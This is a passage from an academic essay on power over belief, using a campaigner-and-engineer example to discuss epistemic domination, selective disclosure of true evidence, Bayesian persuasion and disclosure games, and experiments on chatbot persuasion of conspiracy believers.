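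Forst's replies to earlier critics suggest a broader meaning, in which a person "gives" someone a reason by doing anything that leaves him with a desire and a belief on which he then acts. Pointing a gun at him counts, and Besch observes that spiking his drink might too. Besch argues that even this broader meaning doesn't cover every exercise of power. Suppose someone secretly drugs a village's water supply to keep people off the streets after midnight, and at midnight the villagers are all asleep in bed. He seems to have exercised power over them, although none of them stayed at home for a reason.

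Bajaj and Rossi (2019), in *Noumenal Power, Reasons, and Justification*, also argue that Forst excludes too much. On his view, some restrictions of freedom that people commonly attribute to the successful use of power would count as failures of power. They add that a person can recognise a reason by responding to it appropriately, without seeing it as a justification for what he does. Heysse (2024), in *Power and normativity*, ultimately prefers a definition like Dahl's, which does not mention reasons.

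In his 2018 reply, Forst had already answered similar objections from other critics. He insists he uses "justification" descriptively, for any reason a person accepts as good enough, even if he accepts it out of fear or doesn't know how he came to hold it. He also says he wants to understand social power, in which one person gets another to act. A dictator who can only shoot his subjects has lost this kind of power over them, because they no longer do as he wishes.

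This works well for the dictator, who failed to get what he wanted, but less well for the man who drugged the village, because he got what he wanted. So Besch's case seems to me a good reason to think some power bypasses reasons. But it doesn't help those who deny that the campaigner has power, because someone can accept that drugging a village is power and still say that changing a man's mind with a study is power too.

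Besch's point about triviality is more relevant to the engineer. If a gun and a journal article both "give reasons", we learn very little about either by putting them in the same category. Forst would agree that the category is only a starting point, since he wants a neutral concept for comparing different ways of influencing people's minds. To compare them, we need to know more than whether the campaigner changed the engineer's reasons.

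### Range of control

We cannot tell from Dahl's formula whether the campaigner could also have moved the engineer in the opposite direction if she had wanted to. That depends on her range of control, which I define as the set of outcomes she could bring about at will, given the facts.

Suppose that the engineer will stay silent unless something changes his mind, and that the available studies either all support publication or all count against it. Suppose also that the campaigner's threats are credible and her forgeries are good enough to fool him. The table shows what she can get him to do.

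| Her method | If the studies support publication | If the studies count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Publish or stay silent, as she likes | Publish or stay silent, as she likes |
| Forged studies | Publish or stay silent, as she likes | Publish or stay silent, as she likes |
| Showing him every study | Publish | Stay silent |
| Showing or withholding real studies | Publish or stay silent, as she likes | Stay silent |

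With threats or forgeries, the outcome depends on what she wants and not on what the real studies found. If she shows him everything, it depends on the studies and not on what she wants. When she can choose whether to show them, she has more control, but she still cannot get him to publish if the evidence is against it. (If the studies are mixed, she may gain more control by choosing among them.)

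The original campaigner belongs in the third row if the engineer would have come across the studies anyway, perhaps in a journal he reads. She belongs in the fourth if he would never have heard of them without her. In both cases she shows him the same honest studies and he publishes, but in the fourth she could have kept him silent by not showing them to him. Her range of control therefore depends on his other sources of information as well as on her honesty.

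An influencer may also misjudge which way her evidence will move someone. In an example from Burnell and Reeve, a minister who wants to prevent a strike by water workers points out that only 64 per cent of the union's members voted for it, when the rules require 66 per cent. One undecided member is so impressed by the size of the majority that he joins the strike. Burnell and Reeve say that the figures, not the minister, persuaded him. Threats can also backfire by making people angry, but the minister's figures still worked as evidence, because they told the man something relevant to his decision and he drew his own conclusion.

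The campaigner had some power over the engineer, and luck determined what she could use it for. The political scientist Keith Dowding has written that "Luck is not power", although *Power and luck* (2012), an article criticising his approach, questions how much the distinction explains. The distinction explains only part of the campaigner's case, because she was lucky in what the studies found but still had to find the engineer and bring them to him.

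Range of control matters because it determines what the engineer's decision depends on. If the campaigner can move him in either direction, he has to hope that her purposes are good, but if she can move him only where the evidence points, he is fairly safe even if they are bad. In Lazar's original version of the case, if Alice can only show Bob all the evidence, her commercial motive makes no difference to what he will do. Dowding's *Power and persuasion* (2015) uses two tests for whether persuasion is coercive or manipulative, which are the persuader's intentions and whether she appeals to common reason. Intentions may matter a great deal in judging Alice, but we can't infer from them how far she could steer Bob.

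Lazar also measures power by its degree and scope, which we can combine with this measure. Degree is how substantial and robust the power's effects are, and ranges from revealing or concealing a few facts to brainwashing someone completely. Scope is how much of the person's life the power covers. The campaigner's power has a low degree and a very narrow scope, since it concerns a few studies and a single decision.

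The table also helps explain Lukes's "yes and no". The campaigner had power over the engineer because she caused him to change his mind. But when she shows him all the evidence, the studies and his own values determine what he decides. Her causal role and his autonomy are compatible because they explain different things about the same decision. This is less reassuring when she also chooses which evidence he sees.

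### Power that need not be used

Suppose that everything the engineer learns about injuries comes from a bulletin that the campaigner edits. She has never left out a study or done anything else to steer him, and he is as well informed as anyone in his field. But he is well informed only because she chooses to keep him so, and she could start leaving studies out at any time.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that this kind of dependence makes a person unfree. He says you are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in your choices, whether or not they use it. He calls being subject to such power domination. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases is still dominated, because the master could interfere at any time. In his 2025 preface, Lukes summarises the idea with an image of doors, in which freedom requires both that the doors are open and that somebody restrains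 the doorkeepers. Lukes also quotes Pettit's test that free people can "look each other in the eye" without the fear or deference that another's power might inspire.

The campaigner chooses which evidence to show the engineer. Forst counts withholding important information in order to steer someone as an exercise of power and a form of interference. If that is right, the campaigner's control over the evidence gives her an unchecked power to interfere with the engineer, even if leaving out a study would not change his options.

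*Epistemic Domination* (Harris 2023) names and defines this kind of control. One party epistemically dominates another when the first can control the evidence available to the second, but not the other way round. The standard example is a parent, who tells a young child most of what the child knows and also chooses the child's school, books and perhaps church. A teacher has similar control, but over fewer subjects and for a shorter time. Harris says that epistemic domination comes in degrees and exists even when the dominating party doesn't exercise its control.

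He excludes cases in which the control is mutual, such as a couple who each depend on the other for information. Each has a reason to cooperate, because each could harm the other's interests by misleading them. Each would also find it harder to manipulate the other, because their own picture of the situation comes partly from that person. This helps explain why the original campaigner does not dominate the engineer. The engineer can look for other studies, and he has the firm's test data, which she has never seen. He may know more about the product than she does.

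Harris's definition of epistemic domination is broader than Pettit's idea of domination in one respect. A teacher who works under close inspection still controls much of what her pupils learn, so she epistemically dominates them, but she may not dominate them in Pettit's sense because others can check what she does. Harris accepts that some epistemic domination is unavoidable and that much of it is good for the people subject to it. His definition helps us identify this kind of control, but before deciding whether anyone has reason to complain of it, we need to ask, as Pettit does, whether others can check it.

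Forst holds that people are dominated when others have closed off the space of reasons, leaving them unable to effectively demand a justification or challenge the one they get. He puts less weight than Pettit on protecting a sphere of individual choice, and more on a person's standing to question what others tell him. The engineer's position would improve on both accounts if he could find out which studies the campaigner had considered and make her explain why she had left any out.

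Epistemic domination can harm even someone who keeps her true beliefs. Suppose a person rightly believes a scientific claim, and a government floods her with misleading evidence against it. She may still believe it, but Harris points out that she may no longer be justified, because she now has evidence against it that she cannot answer. If several parties compete to control what she sees, she may end up not knowing whom to trust.

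Merely discovering that someone else controls the evidence can have this effect. Once the engineer learns who edits his bulletin, each study in it becomes weaker evidence for him, because she may have dropped others that disagreed and he cannot tell from reading it whether she did. This happens even if she has been completely honest, and she cannot easily undo it by assuring him that she has.

Rulers who control evidence face this suspicion. Harris (2025) writes in *On Epistemic Domination*, on the Blog of the APA, that heavy censorship is easy to notice and drives people to look elsewhere. Some states therefore prefer "porous censorship", which makes unwelcome information inconvenient to find without blocking it. Scientists meet a milder form of the same suspicion, since they control most of the evidence in their fields and the public can't check much of it. Harris suggests that they be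 more open about their work and make it clearer that individual scientists have different interests, so that people are less likely to see science as a single body with something to hide.

Lazar is concerned with computer systems that have this kind of control over very large numbers of people. He calls them "Automatic Authorities" when people use them to exercise power by substantially determining what others may know, what they may have, or what their options will be. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people relied on search engines and social media for health advice. Lazar thinks the companies broadly meant well, but they still had to decide what to show and what to put first, and there was no neutral way to do it. The change of leadership at Twitter in 2022 showed how easily a company's intentions can change with its owner. Pettit would say that Twitter's users had all along depended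 on the goodwill of whoever was in charge.

This power can be large even when its effect on each person is tiny. In an evenly divided electorate, someone who can make each voter a fraction of a per cent more likely to choose a candidate may be able to decide the election, although she has hardly any power over any one voter. Lazar expects such power to grow as AI assistants select and summarise more of what people read. He thinks some systems may already exercise power themselves, if their behaviour comes from their own learning and nobody effectively controls it. Lukes disagrees and attributes social power only to human agents. The difference may not matter much to the user, since he cannot see what the system has left out in either case.

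Lazar thinks those who run these systems should use them for good ends, follow fair procedures, and have the proper authority to make their decisions. Fair procedures include explaining decisions and letting people contest them. A company could still choose what people see under these limits, but it would be answerable for the choice.

The engineer's firm has the same kind of power over its customers. They cannot see its test data, so what they can learn about the risk of injury depends largely on what the firm decides to tell them. It would have this power even if everything it had ever said about its products were true. The engineer takes away some of this power by publishing the data.

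## How far can true evidence be arranged to steer someone?

Suppose the campaigner can now choose which studies to show the engineer, as well as whether to show him any. Ten studies exist on whether publishing test data prevents injuries. Each had a 60 per cent chance of coming out favourable if the benefit is real, and a 40 per cent chance if it is not. A favourable study is therefore 1.5 times as likely if there is a benefit, and an unfavourable one is 1.5 times as likely if there is none. Four of the ten are favourable. The campaigner gives the engineer those four and doesn't mention the other six. Showing true evidence that favours one conclusion and withholding the rest is called selective disclosure.

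Each favourable study multiplies the engineer's odds by 1.5, so the four together multiply them by about 5.1. If he believes they are the only studies, his credence in the benefit rises from 0.2 to about 0.56. Publishing is then worth about +2.9 to him, so he publishes. If she had shown him all ten studies, the six unfavourable ones would have outweighed the four favourable ones, and his credence would have fallen to 0.10. He would then have been surer than before that he should not publish.

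He could check each of the four studies, find nothing wrong, and do the sum correctly. His only mistake is about how the studies reached him, and he could not correct it by reading them.

The campaigner needed only three favourable studies. Two would raise the credence of the person he wants to persuade to 0.36, just short of the 0.375 at which that person prefers to publish, but three would raise it to 0.46. Even if publication does no good, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least three of ten studies will be favourable. If the person's starting credence of 0.2 is accurate, a campaigner who shows him only the favourable studies will get him to publish about 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for one who always shows him all ten.

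### Propaganda made of real results

Tobacco companies used selective disclosure on a large scale. In 1954, after research had linked smoking to cancer, they set up a research committee that sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The pamphlet emphasised studies that suited the industry and questioned the rest. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway have documented the campaign, but it is hard to separate its effect from the effects of political donations or smoking's popularity using the historical record alone. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, therefore built a computer model in which they could add or remove a propagandist while keeping everything else the same.

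The scientists in the model choose between two treatments. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. In each round, the scientists who favour B try it a fixed number of times, and all the scientists update by Bayes' rule on their own results and their neighbours'. Policymakers do no research. They start out doubtful about B and learn from some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those in which B happened to do badly.

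In many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain that B was better while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse. Nobody had faked a result or done a bad study. The propagandist relied on chance, since a treatment that works 55 per cent of the time will often fail in most of a small number of trials. Weatherall and colleagues found that he did best when B was only slightly better than A, when each study was small, and when each policymaker listened to few scientists. When the studies were large enough, he had almost no influence. If policymakers still listened to the same number of scientists, adding more scientists generally did not help them and often hurt, because more scientists produce more unlucky results for him to pass on.

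The propagandist can also run studies and publish only the ones he likes. If he can afford 1,000 trials of B, a single large study would probably show that B is better and leave him with nothing to publish. He does better with 1,000 studies of one trial each. If B works 55 per cent of the time, about 450 will fail, and he can publish only those to make it look as if B never works. But sharing other people's results was often more effective, and it is cheaper and harder to detect, so on these assumptions he has little reason to risk fraud.

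The policymakers' one large mistake is that they treat the propagandist's results like anybody else's. They may even count a result twice, once from the scientist and once from him. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became less effective, but the pattern was similar. They suggest that policymakers might do better if they allowed for his selection of results, but they did not test this. Like the engineer who mistook four studies for the whole record, their policymakers don't allow for selection, so the model doesn't show how far anyone could steer a person who knew the results had been selected.

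### When the target knows how the evidence was chosen

Suppose the engineer knows that there are ten studies and that the campaigner will show him three favourable ones if she can find them. When she does, he learns only that at least three of the ten were favourable. The chance of that was 99 per cent if there is a benefit and 83 per cent if there isn't, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.2. His credence rises from 0.2 to about 0.23, and he stays silent. The same three studies would have persuaded him if he had thought they were the only ones.

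True evidence can steer a person even if he reasons correctly and knows what the influencer is doing. The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved this in *Bayesian Persuasion*, with a model that gave its name to the field. In the model, the influencer designs what the target will learn, and the target knows the design and updates his beliefs correctly.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report whatever he finds. If he learns nothing, the judge always acquits. If his investigation always shows whether the defendant is guilty, she convicts 30 per cent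 of the time.

The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that is less accurate in a carefully chosen way. Suppose that out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. His investigation incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the innocent, and clears the other 40. The judge knows that half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, which leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting them, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor wants. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that he designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

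Bayes' rule does limit him. A rational person cannot expect evidence to move her credence in a particular direction, because if she did, she should have moved it already. Her possible credences after the investigation must therefore average out to the one she had before:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

But her verdict depends only on whether her credence reaches 0.5, so the prosecutor raises it to exactly 0.5 as often as he can. Under the rule, he must lower it at other times, and he then lowers it all the way to 0. He loses no convictions by doing this, because she acquits whenever her credence is below 0.5.

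### The best design for the engineer

The engineer publishes only if his credence is at least 0.375, and his credences after any evidence must average 0.2. The chance that he publishes, multiplied by 0.375, therefore cannot be more than 0.2:

Highest chance of publication = 0.2 ÷ 0.375 ≈ 0.53

The campaigner can reach this figure by commissioning a pilot study that always comes out favourable if publication would bring a benefit, and comes out favourable 5 times in 12 if it would not. The study might count very minor accidents as injuries, so that the numbers often fall by chance. She tells the engineer all this in advance and promises to show him the result.

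Suppose sixty engineers are in his position, and publication would bring a benefit at twelve of their firms but not at the other forty-eight. The pilot study is favourable for all twelve and for twenty of the forty-eight, so thirty-two engineers (53 per cent) publish. Without the study, none would have. The twelve gain 10 units each and the twenty lose 6 each, so total gains and losses are both 120, and the study's average value to the engineers is zero. If the campaigner had told each engineer the truth, only the twelve would have published, and the average gain across all sixty would have been 2 units.

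No engineer has made a mistake. Each one who publishes knows that his credence is only 0.375 and that publishing is worth no more to him than silence. (To avoid relying on a tie, the campaigner could aim for a credence of 0.4. Half the engineers would then publish, with an average gain of 0.2 across the sixty.)

The same calculation gives the limit for other targets. She could get the colleague who started with a credence of 0.05 to publish at most 13 per cent of the time. The colleague with a family needs a credence of 0.75 to publish, so she could get him to do it at most 27 per cent of the time. She still has no power over the one who doesn't care about injuries, since no credence would make him publish.

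Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating does better for the influencer, provided the target shares her starting credences and updates correctly. So in the earlier case, where she got the engineer to publish 86 per cent of the time, she could exceed 53 per cent only because he misunderstood how she had chosen the studies.

### What the design depends on

The campaigner has to keep her promise to show him the result, even if the pilot study comes out badly and she would rather hide it or quietly run another. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that this is a strong assumption but give cases where it is roughly true. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals accept a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A soft-drink company that runs a public taste test cannot hide the result from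 the people tasting. Kamenica (2019), reviewing later work, notes that the outcomes are the same even if the influencer sees the result privately and may withhold it, so long as everyone knows what she chose to find out and she can prove what she does report.

She also needs to know a lot about her target. If the engineer actually needs a credence of 0.4, a study that takes him to 0.375 will never persuade him. Robertson finds the same weakness in the courtroom example when the judge is loss-averse, meaning that she gives losses more weight than equal gains. A prosecutor who underestimates the judge's loss aversion cannot persuade her at all. Mistakes about the starting credence matter too. If the engineer began at 0.15, the favourable pilot study would take him only to about 0.30. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, studies a prosecutor who, unlike the judge, does not know how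 common guilt is. Tadepalli, in *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist's post about persuasive AI, raises the more basic doubt that in most real cases nobody could list all the possible states of the world, as the model requires.

A target who can respond by degrees is harder to exploit than one with a yes-or-no choice. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist who funds a study to influence a politician. She can set a policy anywhere on a scale and wants the one that is best for society. In this example, the lobbyist should fund either a study that reveals everything or no study at all, depending on how closely his aims match hers. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may distort results afterwards, or that the real payoffs may differ from those in their example. If the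 audience is not fully rational, real lobbying would be more like the four studies than like the pilot study.

### Is free evidence always worth having?

On average, the pilot study left the engineer neither better nor worse off. A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 explains why it did not leave him worse off. If a person can either choose now or look at some free evidence first, then by his own present credences, looking first is worth at least as much as choosing now, and it is worth more if the evidence might lead him to a better choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

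The proof compares two averages. If he chooses now, he must pick one act for every result the evidence might have. If he looks first, he can pick the best act for each result separately, and he can always pick the act he would have chosen anyway. So:

Average over results of (value of the best act given that result) ≥ value of the best single act

If the engineer could learn for certain whether there is a benefit, he would publish in the 20 per cent of cases where there is one and stay silent otherwise. The expected value of doing this is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. Without looking, his best act is silence, which is worth 0. With the campaigner's pilot study, both sides of the inequality are 0, so the study gives him no expected gain, which is the least the theorem allows.

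Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to people who are unsure what their evidence is and update by Jeffrey's rule. But Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem is not a platitude and may be false. Instead of "look before you leap", they advise making your act depend on the answer to a question, and they think looking first is rational only when it is a way to do that.

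Even where the theorem holds, it gives the engineer limited protection. The table assumes that his starting credence of 0.2 is accurate.

| What the engineer learns | How often he publishes | Average value to him |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 |
| The results of all ten studies | 12% | +0.5 |
| The result of the pilot study, whose design he knows | 53% | 0 |
| Whether there is a benefit | 20% | +2 |
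| The favourable studies only, which he takes for the whole record | 86% | −2.0 |

The theorem applies to a person who updates on what he has actually learned, so it is consistent with the last row, where he would have done better not to look. He has learned that the campaigner chose to show him four favourable studies, but he updates as if he had learned that only four studies existed. Under that mistaken view, looking still seemed worthwhile. The theorem therefore cannot reassure him unless he already understands how the evidence reached him.

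The theorem also compares looking at the campaigner's evidence only with looking at nothing. It does not guarantee that the engineer gets the evidence that would help him most, and he loses the difference between 0 and 2 when she designs the study for her purposes instead of his. It also does not guarantee a good outcome once he has looked. Of the thirty-two engineers with a favourable pilot study, twenty publish and regret it. The theorem considers only what the engineer values, so evidence that is worth having for him may harm his firm.

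### When silence gives the influencer away

An influencer may reveal something by withholding evidence. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) models a salesman who earns more commission the more a buyer orders. He may conceal facts about his product but may not misreport them. The buyer assumes that he would withhold a fact only if it were very unfavourable, a response Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so his best reply is to tell her everything. Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year.

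Suppose the product comes in five equally common grades, from 1 to 5, and each salesman can prove which grade he has. If none of them did, buyers would expect grade 3 on average. Salesmen with grades 4 and 5 would therefore prove their grade and sell more. Buyers would then know that a silent salesman had grade 1, 2 or 3, and would expect 2 on average, so salesmen with grade 3 would prove theirs too. That would leave grades 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so salesmen with grade 2 would do the same. Buyers would then know that any salesman who stayed silent had grade 1.

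The same reasoning can cancel the effect of the campaigner's selection. If the engineer knows that ten studies exist and that she would show him every favourable one, then when she shows him four, he can infer that the other six were unfavourable. He ends at 0.10, as if she had shown him all ten.

This works only if the influencer can prove what is true. A salesman who cannot prove that his product is grade 4 gets no credit for it, and a buyer cannot treat his silence as a sign of a worse product. There are exceptions when the influencer chose what to find out. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) gives conditions under which an influencer who acquired his own information reveals all of it, even though he can prove only some kinds of claim.

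*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unravelling also fails when the target doesn't know what evidence the influencer has and she cannot prove that she has nothing more. For example, if investors don't know when a fund began trading, its manager can pass off a long trading record with many low returns as a shorter and better one.

Suppose the engineer's credence in the benefit is 0.5 after reading some honest studies, and he thinks the campaigner may have a later study that settles the matter. She will show it to him if it confirms the benefit and hide it if it refutes the benefit. If he were sure she had it, her silence would take his credence to 0. If he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she has it, her silence lowers his credence only to 0.41, and he still publishes. She can hide a refutation and he will still publish as long as he puts that chance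 at 40 per cent or less.

Disclosure must also be cheap enough, although a small cost does not rule out full disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure remains possible unless some managers would do worse by paying to disclose than if they had revealed the worst possible information for free. Even then, there may be other possible outcomes in which managers disclose only some of what they know.

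Finally, the unravelling argument assumes that the target responds to every small improvement in the news. The salesman with grade 3 speaks up because the buyer will then order a little more. But the engineer either publishes or doesn't, and a customer considering a single item either buys it or doesn't. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer purchases if she expects it to be at least 3/4. If the seller always proved the exact quality, he would make a sale a quarter of the time. Instead, whenever quality is at least 1/2, he proves only that it is. The average quality in those cases is 3/4, so she buys, and he makes a sale half the time.

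This does not unravel, because sellers with quality above 3/4 already make the sale and gain nothing by proving more. Because they don't prove more, sellers between 1/2 and 3/4 can sell too. Those below 1/2 would like to join them but cannot prove something false. The seller does as well as if he had committed to the best design in advance. When Shishkin and colleagues give the buyer a third option, such as a cheaper version of the product, the seller sometimes can no longer do this well. The best design may then require some sellers with quality a little above 3/4 to sell only the cheaper version, but they would rather prove their quality and sell the expensive one.

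The buyer can still defend herself by assuming that "at least 1/2" means exactly 1/2. The seller then has to prove at least 3/4 to make a sale, and she never buys anything she would regret. Shishkin and colleagues note that full disclosure is also a possible outcome of the same game. The engineer could likewise tell the campaigner that he will read any vague statement about the size of the benefit in the least favourable way it allows. He has to mean it, though, because if he believes she is following the other strategy, a favourable average is reason enough to publish.

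### Rival influencers

The engineer's firm wants him to keep quiet. If its lawyer can also show him evidence, the engineer might end up with two slanted accounts instead of one, but he might also learn much more.

In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) return to the courtroom and add a defence attorney who wants an acquittal as much as the prosecutor wants a conviction. Each side can add information but cannot remove what the other has revealed. If the prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge's credence in guilt at 0.5, she will convict, so the defence gains by ordering a further test that might lower it. If the evidence leaves her credence between 0 and 0.5, she will acquit, so the prosecutor gains by ordering a test that might raise it. One side or the other has a reason to keep testing until she is certain, so the only stable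 outcome is that she learns the truth, although the prosecutor alone would have kept some of it from her and the defence alone would have told her nothing.

The firm's lawyer could do the same with the thirty-two engineers whose pilot study was favourable. They are exactly at the tipping point, so almost any further test would make some of them keep quiet. If the campaigner and the lawyer both continue until neither can gain, only the twelve engineers with a real benefit will publish, and the average value across the sixty will rise from 0 to 2.

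This result depends on strong assumptions. Tests are free, both sides can run any test they like, everyone can see which tests they have run, and they can prove the results. The rivals must also disagree about everything that matters. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two firms whose products are both good or both bad, or only the second firm's is good. The consumer always learns whether only the second product is good, because the firms' interests conflict on that. But she may never learn whether both are good or both are bad, since each firm would like her to think that both are good. In another version of the courtroom example, the defendant is a confessed terrorist and the question is whether interrogators tortured him. Both attorneys want to keep the answer from terrorist organisations, and if they care about this enough, neither reveals anything.

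Adding a second sender can even leave the target worse off. Gentzkow and Kamenica construct a case in which two senders with identical aims are willing to inform the target about an important question or a trivial one, but not both. Each may answer the trivial question because the other does. A single sender would have answered the important one, and both senders and the target would have been better off.

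Other work suggests that competition between senders usually leads to more disclosure. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), rivals try to get one receiver to choose their proposals by disclosing how good the proposals are. Each discloses more as the number of rivals grows, and would disclose everything if there were infinitely many. Wu and Ye tested the basic idea experimentally in *Competition in Persuasion*. A lone sender used a noisy test, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict. When two senders revealed information publicly, one after the other, they disclosed more in total than the lone sender did.

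However, someone who hears both sides may still be missing some of the evidence. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to present controversial subjects in a balanced way. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced their propagandist with a journalist who reported one result for each treatment in every round, the policymakers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist had reported two results at random. The engineer would have the same problem if the campaigner showed him her four favourable studies and the lawyer answered with four of the six unfavourable ones. The eight studies would cancel out and leave him at 0.2, whereas all ten would take him to 0.10. If the lawyer showed him all six, he would have the full record and reach the right credence, even if he never suspected that either of them was selecting.

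### Independent evidence and knowledge of the influencer's aim

The engineer can also look for evidence himself. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a judge who has just heard incriminating evidence would benefit from even a little more information, since she is indifferent between the two verdicts. The engineer is in the same position after a favourable pilot study. Suppose he then checks his firm's own data, and the check is as weak as one of the ten studies, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 either way. A favourable result raises his credence to 0.47, and he publishes, while an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.29, and he doesn't. The campaigner's success rate drops from 53 per cent to about 25 per cent.

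If she knows in advance that he will make this check, she should commission a better pilot study, one whose favourable result raises his probability to 0.47. He will then publish even if his check goes against her. This succeeds 42 per cent of the time, and the average value to him is about 0.67 instead of 0. His check never changes his decision, but he still benefits from it because she has to give him evidence strong enough to outweigh an unfavourable result.

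The policymakers in the tobacco model also did better when they listened to more scientists. Comparing many sources can expose a propagandist, whose results will look too one-sided next to everyone else's. But the sources have to be independent. Ten newspaper articles about the same four studies contain no more evidence than the studies themselves, and anyone who counts each article separately will become too confident.

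If the engineer knows what the campaigner wants, he can infer which kind of evidence is likely to be missing, but not how much. Suppose he realises that she has shown him every favourable study and no others. If he thinks there were five studies in all, his credence will be 0.46 and he will publish, but if he thinks there were six, it will be 0.36 and he won't. He could look up the number in a public register of studies, but without one he has to guess. A general rule of distrust may not serve him well either. Weatherall and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them in which some reasonable-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources left a community permanently polarised. He would do better to ask the campaigner how many studies she looked at. If she answers truthfully that there were ten, his credence falls from 0.56 to 0.10, even though she hasn't told him what any of the other six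 found.

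## How strongly does evidence move people in experiments?

Employees tend to think that a firm's secrets should stay secret. In *The Disclosure of Organizational Secrets by Employees*, Franklin (2017) asked 130 business students, and then 164 other people, mostly working adults, to read short stories about someone with such a secret. In one story, Tom runs a plant for a chemicals firm that has a new way of making methanol. A manager from a rival firm takes him to lunch and says the rival may offer him a better job in exchange for his knowledge. Readers rated several statements about whether Tom should tell the rival. Their average support for telling was about 2.8 on a 1-to-7 scale in both surveys.

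Each reader then read a second story, in which the secret was worth more to the firm, or only a few trusted insiders knew it, or both. People who thought the secret was more valuable to the firm supported disclosure less, with a correlation of −0.50 among the students and −0.28 in the second group. Franklin also measured the status an employee gains from being one of the few who know, which the study calls the "social value of concealment". Students who thought keeping the secret brought more of this status supported disclosure less (−0.36), but the correlation was close to zero in the second group (−0.07).

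These correlations don't show that learning a secret's value changed anybody's mind. The stories shifted readers' ratings of the secret's value by at most about half a point, and the version a student read had no significant effect on support for disclosure. Some students may have disapproved of leaking from the start and rated the secret as more valuable for that reason.

Readers who were unwilling to take risks in the situation also supported disclosure less (−0.43 and −0.49), as did those who said that being honest, fair and caring was central to who they were (−0.26 and −0.27). The engineer's conscience may therefore have helped to keep him silent before he met the campaigner. But Franklin's stories deliberately left out whistleblowing. Only a rival firm stood to gain from disclosure, and nobody read evidence that it would help the public. The surveys suggest the engineer's initial attitude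 to disclosure, but we need experiments that give people evidence to see how far the studies could have changed it.

### Persuasion with the facts taken out

When a person presents evidence, her manner and reputation can also influence the listener. Researchers can avoid much of this influence by having a chatbot built on a large language model present the evidence instead. They can also tell the chatbot to leave out the facts and measure how much of its persuasive effect remains.

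In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used chatbots to argue with people who believed conspiracy theories. Each participant named a theory and explained why it seemed convincing, and the chatbot answered those reasons. The effects were unusually large, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in the two experiments, and lasted at least two months. In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same researchers tried to find out why the conversations worked. They recruited 2,193 American adults for two more experiments and changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

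| Version | Average fall in belief (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Participants know that the chatbot will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Chatbot tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Chatbot keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Chatbot persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
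| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly weaker than the standard conversation in the same experiment. In that version, the chatbot still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. For example, it might ask someone who doubted the official account of the September 11 attacks to think about the victims. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Belief fell about a third as far as in the standard conversation. Some of that fall may not have been due to persuasion, since people who discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions, also lowered their ratings slightly.

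The other comparisons are less decisive. In the first experiment, Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the standard effect, so a friendly tone might have a smaller effect that they missed. Telling the chatbot to avoid facts removed several things at once, including citations and precise detail, so the experiment doesn't show which of them people responded to.

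The second experiment's standard conversation lowered average belief from 80.5 to 65.9. If we treat these averages as one person's credence in per cent, the odds on the theory fell from about 4.1 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1. A Bayesian would change his odds this much after seeing evidence that was about 2.1 times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. Evidence of the same strength in favour of publication would raise the engineer's credence from 0.2 to 0.35, just short of the 0.375 at which he prefers to publish. Most participants also stayed on the side of the scale's midpoint where they began, though 23 per cent of those who started above it finished below it.

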